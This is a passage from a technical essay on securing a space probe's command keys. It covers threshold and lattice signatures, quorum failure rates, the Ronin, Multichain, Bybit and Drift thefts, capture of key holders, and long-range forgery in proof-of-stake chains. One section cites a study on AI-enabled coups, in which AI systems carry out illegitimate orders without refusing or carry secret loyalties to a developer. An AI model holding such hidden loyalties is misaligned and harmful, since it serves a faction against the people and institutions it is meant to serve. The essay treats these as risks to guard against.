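- Holders 2 and 3 find a slope of 5 − 2 = 3. Two steps back from 2 gives −4, or 7.

One share reveals nothing about the key. Holder 1 knows that the line passes through 10, but exactly one slope fits each of the eleven possible keys. As with the Wegman-Carter codes described earlier, unlimited computing power doesn't help. For a higher threshold t, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that takes t points to determine.

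If the holders combine their shares every time they sign, the whole key appears on one computer, and whoever controls that computer can keep a copy.

### Signing without assembling the key

A threshold signature avoids this by having each holder do part of the signing. It works well with Schnorr signatures, in which the signer picks a random number r, derives a number c from the message, and publishes r + cs, where s is the private key. Computing r + cs takes only addition and multiplication, so holders can each compute a piece with their own shares and add up the pieces.

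The shares above can show how. The public key is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23. The remainders of the powers of 2 after division by 23 repeat every eleven steps, so exponents need only remainders after division by 11. Holders 1 and 2 want to sign HOLD, whose letters add up to 39.

1. Holder 1 picks the random number 1 and holder 2 picks 5. They publish 2¹ = 2 and 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9, and multiply these to get 18.
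2. Both add 18 to HOLD's 39 and get 57, which leaves 2 after division by 11. This is c.
3. Two times holder 1's share minus holder 2's share gives the key, so their weights are 2 and −1. Holder 1 computes 1 + 2 × 2 × 10 = 41, which leaves 8. Holder 2 computes 5 − 2 × 2 = 1.
4. They add 8 and 1. The signature is the pair 18 and 9.

The probe computes 2⁹ = 512, which leaves 6 after division by 23. It then multiplies 18 by the square of 13 and gets 3,042, which also leaves 6, so it accepts. A single signer with the key 7 and the random number 6 would have produced the same pair. The probe can run this check without any record that there are several holders, and it can't determine which of them signed.

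FROST, which Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published in 2020, is a full-sized version of this method. Each holder uses two random numbers per signature and ties them to the message, which stops an attacker from mixing pieces of several signatures in progress at once. Holders can exchange the first set of numbers in advance, so they need only one more exchange when a message arrives. If the farthest holder lived four light-years from the rest, signing would take about eight years, which is acceptable for a title decision.

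In the example, the dealer knew the key. Real holders can share a key without a dealer if each draws a random line, sends every other holder one point on it, and adds up the points received. The key is then the sum of the lines' starting values, and nobody learns it.

The keepers of the internet's root key have not gone this far. The module that the crypto officers unlock together contains the complete key. Porechna (2026) points out in *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* that an attacker who gains use of the key inside such a module bypasses everyone whose approval is supposed to be required.

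### Refreshing shares and replacing holders

A thief might steal one share this century and another in the next. To prevent him from combining them, the holders can change all the shares without changing the key. They add a random line that starts at zero, such as 4x. The holders' shares change from 10, 2 and 5 to 3, 10 and 6, and any two of the new shares still give the key, 7. If the thief combines holder 1's old share with holder 2's new one, he gets 2 × 10 − 10 = 10 instead of 7. In practice each holder contributes a random line, so no single holder knows how the others' shares have changed.

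Holders can also pass the key to a different group. Suppose holders 1 and 2 hand over to four successors. Each holder multiplies its original share by its weight and takes the remainder, which is 9 for both, and 9 + 9 leaves a remainder of 7. Holder 1 hides its 9 in the line 9 + 2x, and holder 2 hides its 9 in 9 + 4x. Each holder sends every successor a different point on its line. Each successor adds the two values it receives, and the resulting shares, 2, 8, 3 and 9, lie on the line 7 + 6x. Any two successors can now sign, and the public key is still 13.

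For a probe, this has a large advantage over key rollover. Home can replace the key holders 100,000 times without sending a message, and a probe that has received nothing for a million years still has the right public key.

However, the old shares continue to work. If holders 1 and 2 keep copies of 10 and 2 after they retire, they can sign orders forever, and the probe cannot detect that they have left. A probe that follows a rollover eventually drops the old key, whereas security here depends on enough retired holders destroying their shares. Refreshing also doesn't remove a thief who controls a holder rather than just a stolen copy, because that holder will receive a new share. And if someone breaks the signature scheme, they can forge orders without any shares.

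### How many holders, and how many signatures

Suppose each share has a 10% chance of being lost and a separate 10% chance of being captured in each period between refreshes. Let the holders also rebuild any lost shares at each refresh, provided that enough of them are left to do so. If all events are independent, the chance that a thief captures at least t of n shares in one period is

P = Σ C(n,k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from t to n

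where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k holders out of n. The chance that the group can't sign is the same sum starting from k = n − t + 1, because losing that many shares leaves fewer than t.

| Signatures needed | Group cannot sign, per period | Thief can sign, per period | Thief can sign at least once in 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% | almost certain |
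| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 0.09% | 59% |
| 8 of 15 | 0.003% | 0.003% | 3.3% |
| 11 of 21 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.14% |

At these rates, IACR's rule change makes a lockout about ten times less likely and collusion 28 times more likely. That may still be a good trade-off for an association that has just lost an election because of a missing key share, but neither three-holder rule would be adequate for a probe.

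A key that any five of nine shares can rebuild looks safe for a single period, but over 1,000 periods a thief has a 59% chance of capturing five shares within the same period at least once, even if the holders refresh the shares each time. The holders also have a 59% chance of losing five shares in one period, after which they can't rebuild the key. The chance of avoiding both is about 17%. Without refreshing, a thief could accumulate shares and would probably have five by the seventh period.

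In theory, larger groups do much better. With 11 of 21, a thief's chance per period is about 1 in 740,000. With 16 of 31, it is about 1 in 146 million, so the risk over even 100,000 periods would be less than 0.1%.

Protecting each share better helps even more than adding holders. If the risk to each share falls from 10% to 1% per period, the risk to a 5-of-9 group falls by a factor of about 73,000. Home could get much of this benefit by refreshing the shares more often. Refreshing ten times as often would cut the chance of capture over the original period from 1 in 1,100 to about 1 in 6.5 million, provided the thief only copies shares and doesn't take over the holders.

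Home can also set the threshold above a bare majority if it fears theft of key shares more than their loss. Requiring seven of nine shares reduces the chance of capture to about 1 in 330,000 per period but raises the chance of a lockout to 5.3%. A lockout leaves the galaxy's resources unused, as an over-strict probe does, but home can't fix it by sending the order again with better proof. It would need a standby key held by a different group.

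All these figures depend heavily on the holders being independent. Suppose that in nine periods out of ten each of 21 holders faces a 5.6% risk of capture, and in the tenth, perhaps during a war, each faces 50%. The average risk is still 10%. But in a bad period the thief has an even chance of getting at least 11 shares, so his overall chance is about 5% per period, some 37,000 times the figure for constant risk. Adding holders wouldn't help, because with any odd number of them his chance of getting a majority in a bad period would still be 50%. If the risk in bad periods were above 50%, a larger group would be less secure than a smaller one. Home should therefore worry more about whether one employer, supplier or conqueror could reach most of the holders than about how many there are.

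### Threshold signing that resists quantum computers

FROST produces Schnorr signatures, which normally use elliptic curves, so Shor's algorithm would break them. The alternatives a probe needs are much less mature. NIST has asked for proposals for threshold schemes, but Porechna notes that its ML-DSA and SLH-DSA standards cover only single signers.

Lattice signatures look promising because they have nearly the same form as Schnorr's. The signer again publishes r + cs, but r and s are now lists of numbers, and the entries of the result must be small. *Thresholding Post-Quantum Signatures* (De Sclavis, Nardelli and Pedicini, 2026) explains why this size limit makes sharing harder. The weights that combine Shamir shares can be very large, which makes the entries of the pieces large too. An attacker who collects enough of one holder's pieces, from signatures made with different partners, can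 solve for that holder's share.

ML-DSA adds a further complication because the signer has to check each attempted signature, discard it if it might reveal something about the key, and try again. A single signer can do this in private, but several holders signing together have to make the check without any of them seeing the key it depends on. *TALUS* (Kao, 2026) describes how doing this on shares takes several rounds of messages, and how existing designs have to trade the number of rounds against the number of holders.

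One way to avoid the check is to add so much random noise that no attempt reveals anything useful. According to *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), this increases signatures to about 17 kilobytes, roughly five times the normal size, and ordinary ML-DSA software can't verify them. Another way is to give each holder several shares that combine without large weights. In the most direct version, the number of shares is C(n, t − 1), which grows from 126 for 5 of 9 holders to 352,716 for 11 of 21. Hermine, a 2026 scheme that De Sclavis and colleagues describe as the closest lattice equivalent to FROST, uses a more efficient kind of sharing. It remains practical with up to 64 holders, needs one round of messages after some preparation, and can identify a holder who cheats.

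Several of these difficulties hardly matter to a custodial probe. Its builders write the software that checks signatures, so they don't need to match a standard format. An extra 17 kilobytes adds little to a title decision, and holders who sign a few times a century can tolerate many rounds of messages. Two objections are more serious. Few people have tried to break the new schemes, and Anthropic's November result lowered confidence in the structured lattices that ML-DSA and its relatives use.

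### Why hash-based keys are hard to share

Hash functions would be a safer foundation, but they lack the simple arithmetic that makes keys easy to share. If a key is the sum of two shares, its hash is not the sum of the shares' hashes. SLH-DSA derives all its secret values from one short seed by hashing, so shares of the seed don't give the holders usable shares of those values. Porechna cites a 2026 result by Kondi, Kumar and Vanegas. In their model, the holders have to compute the hash function jointly if there is no trusted dealer or advance preparation and most holders may be dishonest.

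They could do that with general methods for computing on secret data, but slowly. *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Signatures* (2023) counts 321,553 hash calculations in one signature under SPHINCS+, the design behind SLH-DSA, and estimates that computing them jointly would take about 85 minutes, perhaps several hundred. That is far too slow for a website but acceptable for home. The drawback for home is that the software is complex, and a bug in it could expose the seed.

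One-time signatures such as Lamport's are easier to share if the holders trust a dealer. Signing only reveals secrets that already exist, so a dealer can make the keys in advance, split every secret into random pieces, give the pieces to the holders and delete the originals. To sign, the holders publish their pieces of the secrets that match the message. A method by Kelsey, Lang and Lucks (2025) works roughly this way and uses a large stored table to help combine the pieces.

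The holders must still never sign two messages with the same one-time key. If any five of the nine holders can sign, two groups of five might unknowingly use the same key for different decisions. Kelsey and his co-authors therefore give each group its own batch of keys. Nine holders can form 126 groups of five, so a stock of ten thousand keys provides about 79 for each group. If 11 of 21 holders had to sign, home would need 352,716 keys to give each group one.

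PRAWNS, a design so far only previewed, would avoid these separate batches. It requires t to be greater than (n + f)/2, where f is the number of corrupt holders. A bound like this works because any two groups of t holders share at least 2t − n members. If that is more than f, at least one honest holder belongs to both groups and can refuse to sign the second message. A five-of-nine scheme would then tolerate no corrupt holders, while a seven-of-nine scheme would tolerate four. The preview doesn't settle how to create the key without a dealer, and Porechna found no complete threshold version of SLH-DSA that works without one.

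A dealer may be more acceptable for a probe than for most users, because people at home could create the keys once, in a public ceremony before launch. But a dishonest dealer could keep a copy of all the keys, and nobody would find out until a forged decision arrived.

### A list of separate signatures

Home can avoid most of these problems by not dividing a key. The probe could carry nine ordinary public keys, one for each holder, and accept an order that has valid signatures from any five. Each holder makes a key and signs alone, without a dealer or any joint calculation.

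Blockchain designers often avoid collecting separate signatures because every computer on the network has to store and check each one. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) says that a committee using ML-DSA must use a special threshold scheme, produce a compact proof that covers all the signatures, or check each one separately. Hash-based signatures are larger, and *QUASI* (2026) notes that those from independent signers don't combine into a compact form. A probe can handle the extra size. Five signatures under the largest version of ML-DSA take up about 23 kilobytes, and five 512-bit Lamport signatures take up about 164 kilobytes.

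The quorum calculations above also apply to a list, but only for a single period, because a list has no shares to refresh. If a thief copies a holder's key, that key stays valid until the probe receives a message replacing it. Home has to replace the keys one by one, with all the difficulties of a rollover, and a probe that misses the messages may still accept the keys of five holders who died long ago. But a probe that receives them stops trusting retired holders, whether or not they destroyed their keys. The list also shows who signed, which would help home investigate a false order.

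Porechna of EternaX Labs has proposed combining the two by requiring both separate signatures and a seal made from a shared secret. The holders can refresh their shares of that secret and keep the same secret when they change signature schemes. A similar rule for a probe would force a thief to defeat both systems, but home would lose control if either one failed. A probe would also have to be able to check the shared part without storing the secret, since a thief can open a probe.

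With a list, holders can use different signature schemes, but the rule is only as strong as the weakest set of signatures it accepts. If five of the nine keys used ML-DSA, someone who broke ML-DSA could sign alone. If three holders used ML-DSA, three used SLH-DSA and three used Lamport signatures, breaking one scheme would give a forger only three of the five signatures needed, and he would still have to capture two of the other six keys. If he started with none of those six and each had a 10% risk of capture per period, his chance of holding at least two would be about 11% after one period and 32% after two, since a stolen key works until home replaces it.

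## How threshold signing failed at Ronin, Multichain and Bybit

Most of the quorum figures above assume that nine keys have nine independent holders. Ronin, Multichain and Bybit, three cryptocurrency businesses that relied on quorums, together lost about $2.2 billion between 2022 and 2025. In each case, the key holders were less independent than the quorum rule implied.

### Three quorums and what defeated them

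Ronin is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, created by the company Sky Mavis for the online game Axie Infinity. Users reached it through a bridge, a service that locks up their money on one blockchain and issues matching tokens on another. Ronin's bridge released money when five of nine validators signed, and Sky Mavis ran four of them. The Axie DAO, an organisation linked to the game, ran a fifth, and in November 2021 it let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a surge of users. The arrangement ended in December but, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*, nobody withdrew the permission. Sky Mavis could therefore still obtain five signatures by itself, and on 23 March 2022 a thief inside its systems obtained all five.

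Nobody noticed the Ronin theft for six days. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) recounts that staff discovered it after a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. Blockworks' *Sky Mavis' Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M* put the loss at roughly $625 million.

At the 10% risk of capture assumed earlier, a thief's chance of getting five signatures rises from 0.09% with nine independent holders to at least 10% when one company can obtain all five. Withdrawing the Axie DAO's permission would have cut that chance only to about 4%, because a thief with Sky Mavis's four keys would have needed just one of the other five. Ronin raised the threshold to eight after the theft. It had chosen five because some validators kept falling behind, and with a threshold of eight out of nine, any two slow validators can block every withdrawal.

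Multichain, another bridge, had a stricter stated rule. It divided its keys among 21 nodes, or 42 for some blockchains. Lavi_54 and dabar_90 wrote in *Cross-Chain Gauges & Ecosystem Assessment* that 11 of the 21 nodes were enough to sign. But the team claimed a two-thirds threshold in a review by Uniswap DAO, which governs a large cryptocurrency exchange. The reviewers could not verify the threshold or establish that different people ran the nodes, which Multichain had described as "independent entities" in *Cross-Chain Bridge Assessment Process*, a discussion on Uniswap's forum.

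Chinese police arrested Multichain's chief executive on 21 May 2023. On 7 July someone moved more than $127 million out of the bridge, and about a week later the company confirmed the arrest and shut down. Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun's Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023) quotes the company's statement that the node servers ran under the chief executive's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could access.

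In *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (Singapore High Court, 2024), a customer claimed that the user agreement had promised nodes "incapable of one-person control". Multichain did not defend the case, so the court relied mainly on the customer's account and made no finding about insiders. DL News' *Singapore court ruling fans suspicions the $125m Multichain hack was an inside job* reported that, a year after the loss, the customer still did not know who had moved the money.

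Bybit, a Dubai exchange, did have separate signers. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) describes an account that three of six people could control together. On 21 February 2025 the chief executive and two other executives approved what looked like a routine transfer. Hackers had tampered with the software that displayed it, and the order they approved gave away control of the account. The finance chief telephoned with the news about thirty minutes later, according to a New York Times report carried by Oman Observer, *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025).

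The software came from a supplier, Safe, and the hackers had broken into the computer of one of Safe's developers. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation says outside reviewers found no flaw in Safe's contracts or source code, and Bybit says investigators found no intrusion into its own systems.

| | Ronin | Multichain | Bybit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal rule | 5 of 9 | 11 or 14 of 21 (accounts differ) | 3 of 6 |
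| Controllers in fact | One company could reach five signatures | One person | Three executives of one company, all relying on one display |
| What went wrong | A thief captured the company | Colleagues lost access; someone moved the money | Honest signers approved an order they had not seen |
| Time unnoticed | Six days | Outflow reported the same day; one-person control disclosed about a week later | About 30 minutes |
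| Loss | About $625 million | More than $127 million | About $1.5 billion |

The Ronin theft would have been much harder if Sky Mavis had held fewer of the keys. Multichain's customers needed someone to check who controlled the nodes, which they couldn't learn from the number of nodes. Neither measure would have prevented the Bybit theft, because the signers were different people willingly using their own keys. They needed a second, independent way to see what they were signing.

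Drift, a trading platform, lost about $285 million to a thief on 1 April 2026. BlockSec (2026) reports that two of the five people on Drift's security council had unknowingly approved harmful orders in advance, and that these approvals never expired. Drift had replaced four of the five signers days earlier and lowered the threshold from three to two, according to Rekt's *Drift Protocol*. Halborn's *Explained* (2026) adds that Drift had also removed the delay between approving an order and carrying it out. If home signs some decisions in advance, as the root key's keepers did in the pandemic, it should give each approval an expiry date.

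American investigators blamed North Korea for the Ronin theft, and the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blames it for the Bybit theft. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) also attributes the Drift theft to North Korean actors. One government appears to have kept trying until it found quorums it could defeat.

### How a faction could gain a quorum

The holders of a probe's root key would guard much more than an exchange does. If ten billion galaxies are in reach, one message could assign them all. A briber would need no money, because the false decision could give each of five signers a galaxy and leave him the other 9,999,999,995, and the probes would enforce that division. If a million signatures were required, he could give every signer a galaxy and still keep 99.99% of them.

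A larger quorum is riskier to buy, because each key holder the buyer approaches might report him. If each holder has a 10% chance of reporting him, he has a 59% chance of approaching five without being reported, but only a 0.5% chance with fifty. Home should therefore make reporting safe and well rewarded.

Seizing the holders by force has usually taken many willing helpers. Forethought's study *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this obstacle. Coups have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop one, but AI systems could do the same work without refusing. The risks it identifies are leaders who deploy AI that is loyal to them personally, developers who build secret loyalties into systems that others use, and small groups with sole access to much better AI.

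Secret loyalties seem the worst of these dangers for a quorum. Nine key holders might live in nine countries, each protected by a different police force. But if all nine forces used security systems from one company, and someone there had built a secret loyalty into those systems, that person could reach every holder on the same day. This would resemble the arrangement at Ronin, except that a list of key holders would not reveal it.

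Persuading key holders to sign may take little deception. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that military coups are largely a matter of coordination. Officers want to avoid fighting on the losing side, so plotters try to make their victory look certain. Key holders might reason the same way. Someone who believes four colleagues have already signed has less reason to risk prison by refusing to be the fifth, even if each of those four is also being told that the others have signed.

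Holders could also sign in good faith without knowing what they were signing, as happened at Bybit. Reading a list of ten billion galaxies and their owners at one entry a second would take about 317 years, so the holders would have to trust software to summarise it. If they signed a short rule for dividing the galaxies instead, each holder could read the whole text, preferably on equipment that no other holder used.

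A faction that controls appointments can gain a majority of the holders by waiting for seats to fall vacant. If nine holders served staggered 18-year terms, one seat would fall vacant every two years, and the faction would fill its fifth seat after eight to ten years. With nine-year terms, it would take four to five years. Fixed terms give a briber or blackmailer less time to work on any one holder, but short terms speed up capture by appointment. Home can ease this conflict by having nine separate bodies appoint one holder each, so that a faction must capture five of the bodies.

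A probe would receive a valid signature in all these cases. Home could not rely on a duress signal, a slight change each holder could make to the signature so that the probe ignores it. The probe would have to test for the signal, and anyone who has read its published design could run the same test before accepting a coerced signature.

### Checking the holders

Inspectors from home have to check that the holders are independent, because no calculation can distinguish nine people from one person with nine keys. They could visit all the holders at the same hour and ask each to sign a fresh random number. Multichain might have passed this test, since its node operators apparently had working access until someone revoked it. The inspectors would also have to ask who could take away a holder's key, who pays for the building and equipment, and who could dismiss the guards.

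Past behaviour can provide evidence too. Months before the collapse, critics noticed that Multichain had moved customers' money out of a locked account, which led to the conclusion, reported by Lavi_54 and dabar_90, that the nodes were closely coordinated. Home could test its own holders by sending them improper orders at unpredictable times, to be signed with a practice key that no probe accepts. If five of them signed one, home would know that its quorum was weak before a thief did. These tests reveal carelessness better than treachery, because a disloyal holder can behave perfectly until the order he is waiting for arrives.

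Home could also publish every proposed decision, perhaps for ten years, before anyone signs it. Critics could then compare the published text with what each key holder's equipment displayed, which would make a deception like the one at Bybit much harder. But a faction that already has a quorum could sign without waiting the ten years, and a probe could not detect this from the signature alone. The order would also have to carry proof of publication from a public log.

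Another defence is to let one group approve decisions and a different group veto them. A faction that captured the approvers could still send a false order, but the veto holders could cancel it if the probe had not yet acted.

### The waiting rule

A revocation travels no faster than the order it cancels, so a probe at rest receives the two as many years apart as home sent them. The same is true of the false root key and its correction described earlier. To honor revocations sent up to W years after an order, the probe must wait W years after receiving the order before acting on it.

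The expansion of space lengthens the wait for remote galaxies. Under the purely exponential formula used earlier, two messages that leave W years apart arrive

W / (1 − D/R)

years apart, where D is the galaxy's distance when home sends them and R is 17.4 billion light-years. For a galaxy now 10 billion light-years away, a century at home becomes about 235 years at the probe. If home waits nine billion years before sending the order, the century becomes about 2,800 years. A probe that counted only W years on its own clock would act while valid revocations were still on their way.

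A delay helps only if somebody checks the pending orders. Bybit's money left its account within 13 blocks (under three minutes), according to Curvegrid, and the alarm came after half an hour. A one-hour delay would not have been enough on its own, because people were alerted by the loss itself, as at Ronin, where a customer could not withdraw his money. During a delay the money would still have been in the account, so someone would have had to compare the pending order with what the company had meant to do.

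The same weakness would be worse for a probe, because a faction could send its order in a narrow beam from outside the solar system, and the veto holders might never learn of it. A jammer could also block their revocation, and the probe would carry out the order because it had received no revocation.

The probe can treat silence from home as a veto instead of consent. Every year, the veto holders would send a signed bulletin listing all the orders still in force. The probe would act on an order only after receiving an unbroken series of bulletins that listed it for the next W years. A secret order would not appear in any bulletin, so the probe would never act on it. Jamming would delay a decision without letting a false one through, and because the bulletins carry dates from home, the probe would not need to correct for its own speed or for the expansion of space. The drawback is that the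 veto holders have to keep sending bulletins for W years after every decision, and if they die out during that time, the order never takes effect.

### How long to wait

Waiting wastes little matter, since the Sun radiates away only about 7 parts in 100 billion of its mass in a thousand years. If a galaxy of similar stars were valuable only for its matter, a thousand-year wait would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk of theft by just one in ten billion. For people who want to use the galaxy, a few centuries add little to the 2.5 million years that an order takes to reach Andromeda. People would resent a long wait W most close to home, because an order takes only ten years to reach a nearby star.

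W should probably depend on how long usurpers usually stay in power. The exchanges discovered their losses within minutes or days, but people living under a usurper may know what has happened and be unable to act. The Baltic states regained their independence in 1991, 51 years after the Soviet Union annexed them. With a wait of fifty years, an order sent by the Soviet authorities in 1940 would have taken effect in 1990, before the restored governments could cancel it.

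A long wait also has a risk of its own, since it gives a hostile faction more time to capture the veto keys and cancel a genuine decision. A rough model can balance the two dangers. Let a be the chance that a faction captures the approvers and sends a false order, and let τ be the average time before legitimate veto holders can revoke it. If they are equally likely to recover in any year, the chance that they have still not done so after W years is e^(−W/τ). Let h be the yearly chance that a faction captures the veto keys, and let k be the harm of a blocked decision as a fraction of the harm of a stolen galaxy. When hW is small, the expected harm is roughly

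a·e^(−W/τ) + k·h·W

and it is smallest when

W = τ ln(a / khτ)

With invented values of 5% for a, 50 years for τ and 1 in 10,000 for h, the best wait is about 115 years if a blocked decision is as bad as a theft. If it is only a hundredth as bad, because home can recover the keys and try again, the best wait is about 345 years. Doubling the chance of a false order adds only 35 years to either figure, but doubling the average length of a usurpation raises the 345 years to about 620. Designers would therefore learn more from studying how long usurpers last than from refining estimates of how often they succeed.

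Home could set different waiting periods for different orders. A probe can safely obey an order to build another telescope after a short wait, because home can reverse the order later. The probe should wait the full period before obeying an order to hand over a galaxy, and it could then release the galaxy in stages so that a late revocation would still save most of it.

### When someone captures the veto

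A faction that permanently held the veto keys could block every decision, and the probe could not identify it as the culprit. If the approvers sent ten orders and the veto holders cancelled each one, the probe would receive the same messages whether honest veto holders were stopping usurpers or a faction that had captured the veto was blocking the lawful government.

Limiting the number of vetoes would not solve this. If the veto holders had only three one-time keys, a lawful government could get its fourth order through, but so could a usurper. Letting the approvers replace the veto holders has a similar defect, because captured approvers would replace any honest veto holders before sending their order.

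A third group could break the deadlock. It might hold the standby keys recommended earlier, and its only power would be to join either the approvers or the veto holders in replacing the other group. A faction that captured only one of those groups would eventually lose it, so it would have to capture two groups to keep control. If each group had an independent 5% chance of capture, the chance that at least two were captured would be about 0.7%. Replacing a group should also require a long wait, during which existing holders could publish their objections at home and warn the third group not to join in.

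A power that conquered the whole solar system would capture all three groups at once. Home could guard against that by stationing some veto holders four light-years away. News of the conquest would reach them after four years, and a fleet that left on the day of the conquest at 0.9c would arrive about five months later. They would have time to send a revocation unless the conqueror had dispatched the fleet in advance. Their revocation could reach the probe up to eight years later than one sent from home when the order left, depending on which side of the Sun they were on, so W would have to allow for that delay.

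## How a computer returning to a blockchain can be shown a false history

A probe that loses contact with home for a few centuries has to use whatever messages it can still collect to work out what it missed. Someone with enough retired keys could sign a false history of those centuries and send it to the probe, and every signature would be valid. This is a long-range forgery. Blockchain designers have worried about it for over a decade, because a computer that has been switched off for a few months has the same problem.

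### Old keys and alternative pasts

Ethereum and many other blockchains use proof of stake, in which anyone can become a validator by locking up a deposit, called a stake, in the chain's own currency. Validators sign each new block of transactions, and a block becomes final when validators with two-thirds of the stake have signed it. If a validator signs two conflicting blocks, the signatures prove it, and the other validators can destroy his deposit. This penalty no longer deters him once he has withdrawn the deposit.

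A validator who withdraws his deposit still has his key, which can make valid signatures for the period when he served. Suppose the validators of 2027 have all left by 2030 and an attacker buys their keys. He can go back to a block from 2027, sign a different next block, appoint his own validators and extend this false chain to the present. Computers that followed the chain throughout will reject his version because they already have the real blocks. A computer that was off from 2027 to 2030 receives two histories, both correctly signed at every step from the last block it knows.

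*Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo, 2026) adapts earlier proofs that no cleverer way of checking the signatures would identify the real history. The argument compares a world where history A is real and history B is forged with a world where the reverse is true. The returning computer receives the same messages in both, so it makes the same choice and is wrong in one of them. Access to an honest archive doesn't help, because the attacker can run an archive that gives the opposite answers just as convincingly. The result applies to any computer that sleeps for longer than deposits stay at risk, on any chain where one group of validators can choose the next. Home's key holders would choose their successors in the same way in a key rollover.

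The forgery is also cheap, since former validators lose nothing by selling their old keys. *Insecura*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes generating a false history of a test network in about two days with a tenth of the validators' keys. *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024) found no record of such an attack on any blockchain. That may be because returning computers on Earth can usually ask someone which history is real.

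### A recent hash from a friend

Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin argued in *Proof of Stake* (2014) that proof-of-stake chains should openly depend on outside help to identify the true history. Locking deposits up forever would leave the first validators permanently in charge, so validators must be able to leave, and those who leave can sell their keys.

He called a system "objective" if a newcomer with only the rules and all the published messages would reach the same conclusion as everyone else, and "subjective" if newcomers must also know whom to trust. Proof of stake can be "weakly subjective", meaning a newcomer needs one recent, genuine state of the chain and can then check everything after it independently. Computers on the network refuse to undo more than a fixed number of blocks, set by how long deposits stay locked. Anyone who has been offline for longer than that gets a recent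 block hash from a friend, a website or a software supplier.

Bitcoin developers objected that such a chain is only as secure as the friend who supplies the hash. Buterin replied that people are good at agreeing on an occasional hash, and that a government able to confuse everyone about last year's hash could overpower Bitcoin too. His reply is reasonable for people who can check a hash with other users, but a custodial probe can't do that.

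Ethereum's *Electra -- Weak Subjectivity Guide* currently sets the limit on how long a node (a computer on the network) can stay away at 3,532 epochs of 6.4 minutes each, or about 15.7 days. The limit depends on how quickly the validators can change. If two histories each have two-thirds of the stake behind them, validators with at least a third of the stake must have signed both and could lose their deposits. While a node is away, an attacker can arrange for different validators to join and leave in each history, which shrinks this overlap. *Electra Weak Subjectivity Calculations* explains that allowing a 10% loss of safety means letting the overlap fall from 33% of the stake to about 23%.

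With 36 million ether staked, Ethereum's limits on joining, leaving and merging validators let the overlap shrink by about 1,100 ether per epoch, according to *EIP-8061* (D'Amato and Elowsson, 2025). Losing 10% of the stake, or 3.6 million ether, therefore takes nearly 3,300 epochs, and a fixed withdrawal delay adds 256. The proposal would let validators leave faster and cut the time limit to about seven days. It is part of Ethereum's next upgrade, which developers plan to activate on a public test network on 15 December, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026). They have not set a date for the main network.

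A node that returns after the limit needs a checkpoint, a hash of a recent state of the chain. The node rejects any block that conflicts with its checkpoint, so a false checkpoint makes it reject the real chain. Ethereum's guide *Weak subjectivity* suggests comparing checkpoints from several independent public sources. *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) considers accepting a hash only if enough independent observers report the same chain. This check fails if the attacker controls all the information the user receives.

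A probe in Andromeda that listens without a break receives home's history in order, as a node that is always online does, although 2.5 million years late. That delay is about 58 million times Ethereum's limit, but the limit applies to time spent offline. A thief who steals old keys at home can't get a forgery to the probe before the genuine messages that left earlier. The probe is in danger after a long silence, or if someone nearby breaks the signature scheme and doesn't need the keys. It might then ask other probes what they received from home, but a jammer that caused the silence may have cut them off too.

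### Why accumulated computation fails over cosmic times

Bitcoin uses proof of work so that a returning computer doesn't need to ask a friend which chain to trust. Miners run a hash function repeatedly until one of them finds an output below a target, and that miner adds the next block. Each block is therefore evidence of computing, and a returning computer accepts the chain with the most total computing behind it. *On Stake and Consensus* points out that forgery has no meaning in such a system, because anyone may produce a valid chain and the only obstacle is the amount of computing required.

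That obstacle depends on the attacker being no richer than the honest miners. Suppose home has mined at a constant rate for T years and an attacker has k times its computing power. Home's chain keeps growing while he works, so he overtakes it after

T / (k − 1)

years. If home has mined for a million years, an attacker with twice its power needs another million years, but one with 1,001 times its power needs only a thousand.

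A civilisation that had settled even one star system could have a far greater advantage. Bitcoin's miners use roughly 20 gigawatts, which over a million years would total about 6 × 10²³ joules. The Sun emits that much energy in less than two thousandths of a second. With equally efficient machines and a millionth of a Sun-like star's output, an attacker could redo a million years of mining in under half an hour. Home could prevent this only by spending more on mining than any future rival could. A probe that judged histories by computing power would also give its galaxy to whoever was richest, and preventing that is much of the purpose of custody.

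*Nakamoto Consensus from Multiple Resources* (2025) sets aside very long forgeries of a related kind because they would take too many resources and be so obvious that honest users might refuse to accept them. Neither reason gives a probe much assurance, because the attacker may own a star and the probe has no other users to warn it.

Some proof-of-stake chains rely on Bitcoin for protection. *SoK* (2026), a survey of one family of designs, describes a proof that no proof-of-stake chain can guarantee punishment of safety violations without an outside source of trust. A service called Babylon provides that source by timestamping regular checkpoints from the chain, with security tied to Bitcoin's miners. This works only while no attacker controls most of the computing power behind Babylon, so a probe relying on it would still be vulnerable to an attacker who did. But regularly recording a hash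 where a forger can't later change it is useful even without mining.

### Keys that cannot sign for the past

Key holders can limit what a thief can do with a stolen key by using forward-secure signatures. The public key stays the same, but the holder replaces the private key at regular intervals with one that can't sign for earlier periods.

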